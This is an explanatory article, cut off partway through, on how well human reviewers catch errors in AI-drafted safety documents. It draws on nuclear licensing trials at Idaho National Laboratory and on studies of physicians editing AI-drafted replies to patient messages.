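# Human review of AI-drafted safety documents in nuclear power, medicine and aviation: what it catches and what it misses

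## What a safety document is for, and what its reviewer is asked to do

A safety document is one that a regulator, operator or clinician relies on to judge whether a risk is under control. Nuclear operators, aircraft manufacturers and hospitals have produced these documents for decades, and until recently people wrote all of them. Some organisations now produce the first draft with a language model, an AI system that generates text using patterns learned from large amounts of writing. A qualified person then reads the draft, may edit it and must approve it before anyone uses it. This is called human-in-the-loop review, and its value depends on which errors the reviewer can notice.

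In American nuclear power, one such document is the documented safety analysis, which the Department of Energy requires for its own nuclear facilities. The department's *Documented Safety Analysis (DSA)* defines it as covering the extent to which a facility can operate safely for workers, the public and the environment, and the conditions, boundaries and hazard controls that safety depends on. A preliminary version covers the design before construction. In aviation, a system safety assessment sets out how an aircraft system can fail, how likely each failure is and how it would affect the flight. A medical safety document can be much shorter, such as a clinic's written reply to a patient on a blood thinner who has written to ask whether she should skip a dose before a tooth extraction. The clinic relies on that reply to keep her from bleeding or forming a clot.

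Some industries also use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and Kelly, 2016) reviewed other industries' practice for lessons when it was still an open question whether hospitals should write them.

### A deliverable and a record of thinking

A reactor cannot start without a safety document that the regulator requires. The document is also a record that people worked through the hazards. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) emphasises this second purpose. It argues that nuclear licensing is meant to ensure that the people responsible for the risks understand and control them, and that producing documents is a means to that end. The institute is an advocacy organisation that argues against using generative AI for licensing, but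 a British judge had made much the same point years earlier about documents that people wrote.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case that was formally in order, but very little thinking had gone into it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled his inquiry's findings. The original manufacturers had written the safety case under an outsourcing arrangement. Nobody at the aircraft's home base had any part in it, and very few people there knew it existed. When it was signed off during a slide presentation, 40% of the risks, including the one that caused the accident, were still open or lacked proper mitigation.

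No language model was involved in the Nimrod safety case. People can produce an empty safety document unaided, so a human author does not guarantee the second function. But anything that makes the document easier to produce without making the thinking easier should lead to more documents like the Nimrod one. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable, provided that people treat them as "an aid to thinking".

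### What changes when the author is a language model

Usually, an author drafts the document, a checker compares it with the evidence, an approver signs it for the organisation, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. For Department of Energy facilities, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) makes the contractor responsible for defining the work, analysing its hazards, categorising the facility, preparing the documented safety analysis and setting the hazard controls. The code's *Documented safety analysis* section also requires the contractor to get the department's approval for its methodology, unless it picks one from a published table.

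Preparing the document is thus only one duty among several, but a human author usually learns things from it that never reach the page, such as which number was shaky or which assumption took a week to settle. The checker can ask the author about them. A model asked for its reasons produces new text, which need not match whatever produced the draft. The checker of an AI draft is therefore the first person to think about the document as a whole, and sees it only once it is finished. In this workflow, called draft-first review, the reviewer reads the AI's draft before forming their own view. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical preprint on AI in safety engineering, describes it as the dominant pattern in practice. He also points out that regulators later face a difficulty, because two hazard tables can look identical even when one came from thorough engineering work and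 the other from a model whose output somebody accepted.

How much is lost depends on what the model has to work from. When Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced a drafting tool it was adopting with Microsoft, it stressed that the tool performs no analyses and only constructs licensing documents for people to verify. If engineers have already evaluated the hazards and calculated the loads, the source reports contain their thinking, and the model assembles it. AI Now's objection is weaker then than when the model proposes the hazards itself. It still applies, because an engineer who has to reconcile six reports from different teams may well be the first to notice that two of them disagree.

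AI has also sped up drafting far more than reading. In a test that the Department of Energy (2026) announced in March, a tool from the company Everstar converted a preliminary safety analysis into sections of a licence application of the kind submitted to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates commercial reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the tool generated the 208 pages in one day, compared with four to six weeks for a team. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each page still needs about 35 hours, not including time spent on source documents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) predicts that, in AI research, the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. That seems at least as likely for licensing documents, which are long and repetitive.

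### How a model drafts from source documents

The Idaho tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a language model receives passages from a set of source documents and writes its text from them. The software cuts the source documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user requests a section, the software converts the request in the same way, ranks the chunks by their similarity to it, discards those below a relevance cutoff and passes the rest to the model with the request. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used chunks of 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), took at most four from any one document and set the cutoff at 80%. When they lowered it to 20%, the draft included features that are plausible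 for nuclear plants generally but had no clear basis in the sources. At 100%, the draft left out correct details such as the wind and snow loads. *Draft Feasibility Assessment for Use of AI in Preparing Transportation Safety Analysis* (Carpenter-Graffy and Maheras, 2026) also considers retrieval-augmented generation, for reports on moving small reactors.

Retrieval steers the model towards the sources, but the model can still draw on its training. If a passage misses the retrieval cutoff, the draft has no visible gap to show a reader that something is missing.

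### Five kinds of error

If a model drafts the reply to the patient on the blood thinner from her medical record, the reply can go wrong in five ways. The reviewer needs something different to catch each one.

Her record lists 2.5 mg of the drug apixaban twice a day, but the draft lists 5 mg. This is *a value that contradicts its source*. Both are ordinary doses, so the sentence looks fine. To notice the error, the reviewer needs to have the record open at the right entry, which is much quicker to find if the draft cites it exactly.

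The draft also contains a reminder to attend her regular clotting tests. Patients on warfarin, an older blood thinner, need those tests to adjust the dose, but patients on apixaban do not. General expertise gives a reviewer little protection against *material true of another design or patient*, because the reminder would be correct for a different patient. The reviewer needs to know this patient, or this reactor, in some detail.

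She takes ibuprofen for a bad knee, which raises her risk of bleeding, and the draft doesn't mention it. This is *missing content*, meaning a hazard, assumption or limit that should be in the document but isn't. The draft has no sentence about it to check, so the reviewer needs a list that somebody made without looking at the draft, such as the reviewer's own notes on the case, a checklist, or the hazard analysis of a similar plant.

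The fourth kind is *a conclusion that does not follow from its evidence*. The patient mentioned nosebleeds this week, but the draft cites a normal blood count from March and concludes that the nosebleeds need no attention. The blood count and its date are correct, so a reviewer who only checks each fact separately will pass the paragraph. To catch the error, the reviewer needs the underlying evidence and the skill and time to redo the inference. For an engineering document, that evidence includes the calculation and its assumptions as well as the result.

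Last, suppose somebody once typed her weight as 58 kg instead of 85, and the doctor chose the lower dose partly because of it. A draft that repeats the 2.5 mg perfectly carries *a fault already present in the source*. Carefully comparing the draft with the record makes things worse, in a sense, because it confirms the mistake. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the source set, such as a new weighing, a measurement on the plant, or a second calculation from different inputs. Better retrieval should reduce contradictory values, but it will reproduce this kind of fault more faithfully.

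In one AI-drafted chapter, Sinha Roy and colleagues found wrong values, material from other reactor types and missing content.

### Automation bias

The right material doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't look at it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Siddique, drawing on a well-known review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes it to the way attention works rather than to laziness. If so, telling reviewers to be careful will do little to prevent it.

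The bias leads to two kinds of mistake, both of which experimenters have studied in people such as pilots, radiologists and physicians. A commission error is acting on or approving automated output that is wrong, as when the doctor signs the letter with the 5 mg dose. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not point it out, as when a doctor who would have thought of the ibuprofen while writing from scratch does not think of it while reading a fluent draft. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts that, because of automation bias, a clinician will not independently recover a finding that an AI leaves out. This prediction is based on earlier research, not on measurements of clinicians at work.

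An omission error is a mistake by the reviewer and can involve any kind of defect, so it differs from missing content, which is a defect in the document. Suppose a checking program compares the numbers in a draft with the sources and lists the mismatches. If it misses one, and the reviewer, who has come to work from the list, misses it too, the reviewer has committed an omission error, even though the document contains a wrong value and no content is missing. This may soon happen in practice. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) names a tool for documenting and resolving discrepancies as a near-term priority of the Department of Energy. Such a tool would probably help on balance, but any discrepancies it fails to list will become harder to find.

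### The detection rate

The detection rate, d, is the share of the errors present in a document that a reviewer finds and corrects. If a draft contains N errors, the reviewer removes Nd of them on average, and the expected number left is

N(1 − d).

With 20 errors and a detection rate of 0.7, six remain in the signed document.

However, a review with a respectable overall d can still miss almost all errors of one kind, possibly the most dangerous kind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15 of the 20 errors are values that contradict their source, of which the reviewer finds 90%, and the other five are missing content, of which the reviewer finds 10%. On average, the reviewer corrects 13.5 of the contradictory values and 0.5 of the omissions. The overall rate is still 0.7 and the expected remainder is still six, but 4.5 of those six are now missing content.

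The formula also shows why a better model does not always produce a safer document. If an improved model halves the number of errors in the draft (N) to 10, but reviewers relax and the share they catch (d) falls to 0.4, six errors remain, as before.

Nobody knows N for a real document, because nobody has listed the errors that everyone missed. Organisers usually get around this by adding a known number of deliberate errors, called seeded errors. Figures for safety engineering are scarce. Siddique bases his theory on the probability that an analyst identifies a given safety issue, which is closely related to d. He says that his values are illustrative and that no standard method exists for measuring how an AI draft changes a reviewer's performance.

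### What makes a review meaningful

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* treats approving AI-written output without understanding it as meaningless. That is right but incomplete, because understanding has some fairly ordinary preconditions.

The reviewer has to be competent in the field and in the particular design or patient. Nuclear practice calls such a reviewer a "suitably qualified and experienced person". Being able to write a safety document may not be enough to review one. Haddon-Cave passes on a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly that a safety case needs one person to develop it and another to challenge its assumptions, and that the skill of challenging them is too often absent. The reviewer also needs time in proportion to the length of the document, not to the hours the model took to write it. Yet schedules are getting shorter. The AI Now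 Institute recounts that an executive order of May 2025 gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at most 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor. Finally, the reviewer needs the source documents and calculations, as well as evidence from beyond them to find faults in the sources themselves.

Authority to reject a draft is a different kind of condition. A signature is evidence about a draft only if the reviewer would have refused to sign a worse one. Where refusing would damage the reviewer's standing or make the project miss its deadline, and everyone knows the reviewer will not refuse, the reviewer would have signed any draft.

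An organisation can satisfy all four of these conditions on paper, with a qualification record, a timesheet, a login and a job description. Haddon-Cave made this complaint about safety case audits, which tended to look at the process and not the substance. The fifth condition is therefore that somebody has measured the detection rate, preferably for each kind of error separately. A reviewer may understand every sentence of a draft and still miss a hazard that the draft omits, and only a measurement would reveal that.

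More depends on the review when a model writes the safety document, because the review may be the only point at which a person thinks the whole document through. When an engineer writes it, the review adds to the engineer's own understanding of the hazards. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch only when the draft comes from a model could still be called a double standard, since organisations have long accepted human-written safety documents without measuring this. That objection has some force, and the Nimrod safety case suggests that the old practice deserved less trust than it got.

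## Nuclear power: an AI-drafted safety analysis and what its reviewers found

In February 2026 Idaho National Laboratory published a trial in which a language model drafted part of a nuclear safety document and safety analysts read the result. Sinha Roy and colleagues chose the opening chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis, which describes the plant and site and outlines the safety case. The analysis was for DOME (Demonstration of Microreactor Experiments), a test facility inside the containment structure of an older reactor. DOME can host experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. For the trial, the team assumed that it would host a generic high-temperature gas reactor that exists only on paper.

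### How the team produced the draft

The drafting software was a pre-release Microsoft product, the Generative AI for Permitting Solution Accelerator. It divides the work among agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions. One agent coordinates, and the others search the sources, write the text or review it. All of them ran on gpt-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, because the government cloud service the laboratory uses had not approved a newer generation of models. The software could search the text of the source documents but not their tables or images, and its feature for checking consistency across a whole document was not working.

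The team supplied the results of engineering work that people had already done. These were design descriptions of the containment building, utilities, ventilation, reactor core, cooling system and instruments, and calculations that included a hazards evaluation and an analysis of how components can fail. The team also supplied the laboratory's standard safety report and two industry guidelines.

The people who set up the software were not nuclear safety specialists. They based the prompts for each section on one of the guidelines. It is unclear how much the experts helped, because according to one passage of the report they told the team what content to expect, while according to another the team developed the prompts without expert input.

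### What the safety analysts caught

The safety analysts, who had experience writing such documents, read the chapter and commented in their own words. Separately, the team compared one section with its sources. The faults found in both reviews fall into the five kinds of error as follows.

| Kind of error | Example | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| A value that contradicts its source | A leak-rate limit of 10,500 cc/s where the source has 5,500 | The team, while comparing models |
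| Material true of another design | Boric acid control, emergency core cooling systems, a power of 600 megawatts | The safety analysts |
| Missing content | Few numerical design parameters, unclear safety classifications and system boundaries | The safety analysts |
| A conclusion that does not follow from its evidence | None reported | |
| A fault already present in the source | None reported | |

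The last two rows may be empty because nobody had much reason to look. An overview chapter contains few inferences, and the team treated the laboratory's engineering data as the single source of truth. The reactor is also hypothetical, so nobody could have measured anything.

A careful reader with no nuclear training would have noticed many of the faults. The chapter contained leftover prompt instructions, first-person sentences and fragments of discussions between the agents, which the software had cut off after a fixed number of turns. Some sections summarised what a section of that kind should cover without providing the content.

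Reviewers needed nuclear knowledge to notice other faults. The chapter referred to boric acid, which operators of many water-cooled reactors dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons, and to emergency systems that keep water on the core if a pipe breaks. The generic gas reactor's design relies on neither. The chapter also gave a thermal power of 600 megawatts, which one analyst suspected the model had taken from larger reactors of the same family.

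General expertise was enough to notice the borrowed material because it came from such different plants. For example, 600 megawatts is thirty times the power DOME can host. If the model had borrowed 15 megawatts from another microreactor, the analysts would probably have had to check the design description to notice.

The reviewers also noticed that some critical facts about the facility were missing, and that the chapter had few numbers and no tables or figures. This was partly because some values, such as the shutdown margin (how far the control systems can bring the reactor below a self-sustaining chain reaction), were not yet in the engineering documents, and others were in tables that the software could not read. People who write these chapters for a living know what belongs in them, so they can see such gaps fairly easily. The trial did not test whether they would notice a missing hazard,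 because it did not include the chapters that analyse hazards.

### The leak rate

Sinha Roy and colleagues also had three systems draft the same section, on the plant's major structures, from the same prompt: the Microsoft tool with gpt-4o, ChatGPT running gpt-5.2 (released in December 2025), and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (released ten days before the report's date). The team scored each draft from 1 to 5 on four measures.

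| Measure | Microsoft tool (gpt-4o) | ChatGPT (gpt-5.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

These scores cover a single section, and the report does not state who gave them. Both the software and the model differed, so gpt-4o may not be the only cause of the low scores.

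The team illustrates factual correctness with the leak rate of the containment building, which has to hold radioactive material in after an accident. To test it, engineers raise the pressure inside to 10 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) and measure how much escapes. The design document allows 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. ChatGPT and Claude both reproduced that limit, but the gpt-4o draft gave 10,500, which is nearly double and appears in none of the sources. The team does not trace the error, but the 10 from "10 psig" may have got mixed up with the 5,500.

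The mistake makes the test too lenient. A building that leaks 8,000 cubic centimetres per second would pass the test in the draft but fail the real one. If other engineers had calculated radiation doses outside the building from the correct limit, a building that passed the draft's test could leak almost twice as much after an accident as they had assumed. People do copy numbers from overview chapters, although a test engineer should not look up an acceptance limit there.

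Without the design document open, a reader could have spotted the wrong leak rate only if another section happened to give the right one. The sentence had the right quantity, unit and test pressure, and the number was not absurd. A leak-rate limit depends on the building, so an expert is unlikely to know it by heart. By contrast, 600 megawatts looks wrong at once to anyone who knows that DOME hosts small reactors, as everyone on the project could be expected to.

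The report quotes no expert comments about the leak rate, but this does not prove that the analysts missed an error. The report includes only some of their comments, and the chapter they read may have had the correct figure, since the model's output differs on each run.

### Checking each value against its source

To find such an error reliably, a reviewer has to trace every number in the draft to its source passage, which is tedious. The reviewer then checks the number against the passage, along with its unit, the conditions under which it applies (here, 10 psig) and its role, such as a limit, a measurement or a normal operating value. A number with no source passage counts as unsupported. A reviewer applying that rule would also have caught the 600 megawatts.

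How long this check takes depends mostly on the citations. The gpt-4o draft named the source document in its text but not the section. ChatGPT listed its references without tying them to particular claims, while Claude gave a document and section number for each piece of technical information. As a hypothetical example, if a chapter contains 200 values and each takes six minutes to find in a long calculation report, the check takes 20 hours. If section numbers cut that to one minute per value, it takes a little over three hours. ChatGPT's draft scored 5 for factual correctness but only 2 for traceability, so it was accurate but slow to confirm. A reviewer on a deadline would be tempted to accept its numbers without checking them.

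Even a complete check of this kind covers only what is in the draft. ChatGPT's section received a perfect score for factual correctness but did not mention the reactor protection system, which automatically shuts the reactor down if, for example, the power or outlet temperature rises too high. A section on major structures may not need to describe this system, but the team evidently expected it to.

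### How software settings change what is missing

Settings that the reader never sees can also affect what a draft omits. Sinha Roy and colleagues redrafted the section on major structures while varying five retrieval settings one at a time. When they removed the usual 180-token overlap between neighbouring chunks of source text, the draft covered the reactor building and the auxiliary buildings but did not reliably cover the cooling structures, the containment or the facilities that share the site. Cutting the chunks from 1,200 tokens to 300 had a similar effect, with a lot about the reactor building and too little about everything else. When the software could take only one chunk from each document, the draft read like a template with few concrete details.

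The sources, the model and the request were the same each time. A reviewer who received only the version with no overlap would have had to notice from memory, or from the guideline's outline, that whole structures were absent. (Some of these differences may be chance. The team mentions repeated runs for only one of the five settings.)

When the software added two neighbouring chunks on each side of a match instead of one, the draft contained placeholders, such as a note that dimensions were "to be confirmed" from a particular engineering report. The team counted these as a drop in quality, which they would be in a finished document. But when information is missing, a placeholder is about the most useful thing a draft can give a reviewer, because it marks the gap and names the document to check. A tool that learned to avoid placeholders might produce smoother text that still lacked the same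 information.

### No detection rate

The trial doesn't show what share of the errors the analysts caught, because nobody seeded errors in the chapter or counted those the analysts missed. Sinha Roy and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative and say that no objective standard exists for judging AI-written nuclear documents.

The original plan was stronger. In a methodology report first issued in September 2025 and revised the following March, Sinha Roy and colleagues proposed having the tool write DOME's preliminary safety analysis in the same format as the human-written version that the Department of Energy had approved. Analysts who had not worked on the approved version would compare the two section by section and score the AI's version against a checklist. Department staff would later conduct a mock regulatory review, and the case study would count as a success if the document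 met the Department's acceptance criteria.

The published trial had none of these. The team used a newer document format, whose structure differed too much from the approved document's for a direct comparison. Written comments replaced the scored checklist, and there was no mock review. A comparison with the approved document would have given the team a list of differences, made independently of the analysts, to check the analysts' observations against. It still would not have produced a full detection rate, because the approved document may have errors of its own.

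The laboratory had also intended to measure errors. Lacich's *AI For Permitting*, slides from Microsoft and the laboratory for a Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop, lists DOME's safety analysis as a pilot project and includes a plan to "quantify error rates". But the trial report contains no error rate for the tool or for the people who checked its work.

### How an estimate of 50% became a finding

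The trial's most widely repeated figure is the analysts' estimate that starting from the draft could save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. Nobody timed either method. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the time needed to check every value against its source, which could offset much of the saving.

Later in the same report, Sinha Roy and colleagues present the estimate as an established result. In the section on next steps, they call the 50% reduction "demonstrated" and say that expert review validated it, and in the conclusion they say the experts "confirmed" it. But the estimate came from those same experts, who had done nothing further to test it.

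On 26 March the Department of Energy wrote that a recent study from the same programme had highlighted AI's potential to cut document development time and regulatory review cycles by as much as 50%, while improving accuracy. The analysts had not estimated how long regulators would take. The Department's wording is almost identical to the abstract in the version of the methodology report dated eight days earlier. In that abstract, Sinha Roy and colleagues were describing what their overall approach might achieve, and the report sets out how they would test it, but a reader of the Department's announcement would reasonably take the figure for a result.

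Microsoft's own estimate was looser. Lacich put the saving at 25% to 75% of the cost of compiling new permitting documents.

### The Everstar demonstration

The same announcement was mainly about Everstar's use of a tool called Gordian to turn the preliminary safety analysis for the generic gas reactor into 208 pages of a licence application in one day. According to the American Nuclear Society, Gordian also drew on the laboratory's site-wide safety analysis, the safety analysis for DOME, public regulations and the regulator's document database. Experts wrote instructions for each step, including a rule that the software may use only material it can cite.

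The Department of Energy wrote that an expert then evaluated the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, and that it showed "quality, rigor, and depth". A Department spokesperson told the American Nuclear Society that the reviewer thought the document consistent with what one would expect of a "Revision 0", a first issue that people expect to revise. This second description is more modest but compatible with the first, and neither includes a count of errors. The Department also claimed that the tool had "comprehensively" identified missing information. To verify that, somebody would have to list the gaps without the tool's help, and the announcement mentions no such list.

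The spokesperson named one weakness, the tool's trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor's coolant normally leaves the core at 650 to 750°C and must never exceed 900°C. If a draft gives the operating range as 650 to 900°C, both numbers appear in the source with the right unit, so a reviewer or program that only matches digits will pass them. An operator who relied on the draft could then run the reactor with no margin. The check therefore has to cover what each number represents as well as its value.

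The Department's next steps include a software agent that compares drafts with the regulator's guidance and a rubric that grades the tool's performance. Idaho National Laboratory has also partnered with the company Atomic Canyon on benchmarks for nuclear AI tools, to fill a gap in standard measures described in Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025). All of these would assess the software or its drafts, so finding out what reviewers catch would require a separate test of the reviewers.

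Companies have also begun using such tools in ordinary work. In August 2026, the reactor developer NuScale announced that it was deploying nuclear-specific AI to find and trace engineering and licensing information, with searches up to 80% faster (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News) reports that Atomic Canyon put an assistant for searching the industry's records into general use after a six-month pilot. These are deployments of search tools, not trials of AI drafting, so they add little to the evidence on reviewers.

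### The case against relying on expert review

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, who wrote the AI Now Institute's report, doubt that expert review can make AI-drafted licensing documents safe. Both support nuclear power. Guerra has said on the institute's site that nuclear power is safe partly because people spend so much time on licensing.

They argue that a model can produce text that looks compliant but contains subtle errors and omissions. Even expert reviewers tend to trust such text because of automation bias. A review careful enough to counteract the bias would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. If they are right, an organisation cannot both save time by using AI and get the assurance it wants from the review.

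Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence has aged. They cite a test in which gpt-4o and a version of Claude answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly, but the low scores matter less for a tool that can look up the plant's own documents. They also cite a study in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI, but it used the tools of early 2025 on a different task. A 2025 NASA literature review by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman is more relevant. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, the review found no studies of how automation affects people's performance when they supervise the writing of safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman warned that the new role "might set the human up to fail". The lack of studies is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that reviewers do fail.

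The AI Now Institute's more recent *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further, calling on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting because even tiny errors could have catastrophic consequences. But people also copy numbers wrongly, and the Idaho trial did not compare the draft's error rate with that of a human first draft, so it is hard to know whether a ban would reduce errors in the documents that regulators receive.

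The Department's answer is that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate." Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at the Idaho laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily, a Wyoming news outlet, that AI can get a person 70 to 90% of the way, but that the expert has to examine the result and is ultimately responsible. In FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, Nicholas Buggs, an official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says that when his own agency uses AI, experts are present the whole time and always validate the outputs. A reactor's safety documents also go through independent verification and the regulator's own review.

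The part about design is a good answer where it is true. Engineers had produced the underlying analysis in both tests, and in Everstar's case experts also wrote the instructions. It is less true of the Idaho prompts. The part about validation assumes that experts will find the errors in the drafts. Guerra and Khlaaf accept that experts will read the drafts but doubt that they will find the errors. Harter's figure illustrates the difficulty, because nothing in the text marks the 10 to 30% that still needs work, so the expert has to examine all of it.

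Neither side has yet shown that it is right. The Idaho analysts caught many faults, which counts against the bleakest view of expert review, but an expert could spot most of the reported ones without opening a source. The analysts guess that AI halves the time the work takes, while Guerra and Khlaaf guess that it adds to it. A trial could settle both questions by seeding errors in AI-drafted and human-drafted chapters, giving each to qualified reviewers, and recording the hours spent and the errors left.

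### What better models change

The draft came from gpt-4o, which the government cloud service was due to replace with gpt-5.1 on 31 March 2026. Sinha Roy and colleagues expected the change to produce more detailed drafts that need less human refinement. The two newer models they tried both got the leak rate right.

A better model will also remove the visible faults, which were useful to the reviewer. An analyst who finds a stray prompt or a sentence beginning with "I" knows that the draft is unfinished and probably reads the next page with more suspicion. A clean draft gives no such warning, and people find errors harder to notice when they are rare. The leftover conversations came largely from a limit in the software. A programmer could lift that limit without correcting any of the numbers, and the draft would then look more trustworthy while containing the same numerical errors.

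There is a limit to how much harm this can do. At a detection rate of d, review leaves N(1 − d) of the old draft's N errors. Suppose a better model makes only M errors. Even if its reviewers become so complacent that they find none of them, the new document is better whenever

M < N(1 − d).

If six errors remained after the old review, a model that makes only five leaves fewer, even if reviewers catch none of them. So a large enough improvement in the model outweighs any loss of reviewers' attention, at least if the errors are equally serious.

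Nobody knows N, M or d for a reactor safety document, and the inequality has to hold for each kind of error that matters. ChatGPT's draft, for example, gave the correct leak rate but left out the reactor protection system. Errors in values, at least, can be addressed by requiring reviewers to check every number against its source, however polished the draft looks. Reviewers then do not need a stray prompt as a reason to open the design document.

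## Medicine: physicians editing AI-drafted replies to patients

The Idaho trial produced no detection rate because nobody had put known errors into the chapter. Joshua Biro and colleagues did use known errors in an experiment with primary care physicians, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The physicians reviewed replies to patient portal messages, which are questions that patients send to their doctors through a clinic's website or app. A portal reply is much shorter than a reactor's safety analysis, but in both cases a model writes the draft and a qualified person decides whether it is fit to use.

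### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

Twenty physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area took part in a simulation, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician edited and "sent" AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

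Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so the detection rate for each was 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reports that five physicians caught the ketoacidosis. According to PcMED Project, the average physician missed two-thirds of the four errors, so about seven physicians must have caught each of the other three.

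| Error in the draft | Kind | Physicians who corrected it | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled medication name | Factual | About 7 of 20 | About 35% |
| Outdated vaccination guidance | Factual | About 7 of 20 | About 35% |
| Possible blood clot not recognised | Missing content | About 7 of 20 | About 35% |
| Ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | Missing content | 5 of 20 | 25% |

Only one physician corrected all four errors. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four per error edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those reviews as careful.

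On these numbers, the physicians corrected about 35% of the factual errors and 30% of the missing content. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, also read Biro's results as showing roughly equal rates. They suggest that a tendency to overlook omissions in particular is a weakness of AI checkers rather than of review in general. Two errors of each kind are weak evidence for that conclusion. With only 20 physicians, an observed rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 47%.

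These omissions were also easier to notice than many, because the patient's message contained the warning signs and a physician could see from it alone that the draft didn't address them. When a hazard appears in neither the draft nor its sources, the reviewer has to notice it without that help.

### What a clinic would send

Suppose a clinic's model writes 1,000 drafts and 2% of them contain an error of this sort. That makes 20 faulty drafts. With a detection rate of one third, the number of faulty replies that reach patients is

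20 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 13.

Seven to nine of the 20 faulty drafts would go out exactly as the model wrote them. Review would lower the share of faulty replies from 2% to 1.3%, a reduction that a somewhat better model could achieve without review. To reach one faulty reply in 1,000, the physicians would have to catch 95% of the errors.

The true number could be higher or lower than 13. More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Biro and colleagues suggested that the mostly sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. But no real patient was waiting for these replies, and a physician who knows the child may read more carefully.

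The experiment also cannot show how much of the problem comes from the AI, because no group of physicians checked drafts written by people or wrote their own replies. A tired physician writing from scratch might also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. Medical Economics lists several possible explanations, including automation bias, burnout and a failure to consider other diagnoses once a plausible one is on the page, but the design cannot separate them. A clinic choosing between AI drafts and physician-written replies needs a study that compares the two. But the detection rate is already a problem for any clinic that tells patients its replies are safe because a doctor checks every one.

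The physicians did not seem to know how much they had missed. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% (15 physicians) called the drafts safe to use. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a fictitious patient a reply containing a mistake.

### How a draft shapes the reply

An earlier experiment, published by Shan Chen and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, did include replies that physicians wrote unaided. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that several of the researchers belonged to, GPT-4 generated 100 scenarios about cancer patients, each with a question, and six radiation oncologists answered the questions themselves. They later edited GPT-4's answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and in 31% of cases they thought a person had.

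The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the oncologists had written by hand. This may have been a good thing. The drafts contained more educational material than busy doctors usually provide, and the oncologists may have kept it because they thought it useful. But it also means that the drafts largely determined what the replies covered. If a draft omits something the physician would have written unaided, the edited reply may omit it too.

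Chen and colleagues judged that 7.1% of the drafts could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could put the patient at risk of death. Most often, the draft had failed to urgently tell the patient to seek care. The errors about the blood clot and the ketoacidosis in Biro's experiment were similar.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so those percentages are a poor guide to current drafts. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from the hospital software company Epic with drafts from two newer systems, which used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 51 radiation oncology messages. Six clinicians who did not know the source rated Epic's drafts at 2.95 out of 5 on average and the newer ones at 4.27 and 4.39. They also thought the newer drafts would take less effort to edit. The study did not measure editing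 time or establish that the drafts were safe. A draft's influence on its editor probably depends more on people than on the model, and clinicians will probably make few changes to a draft that looks as if it needs little editing.

### How much editing a draft needs

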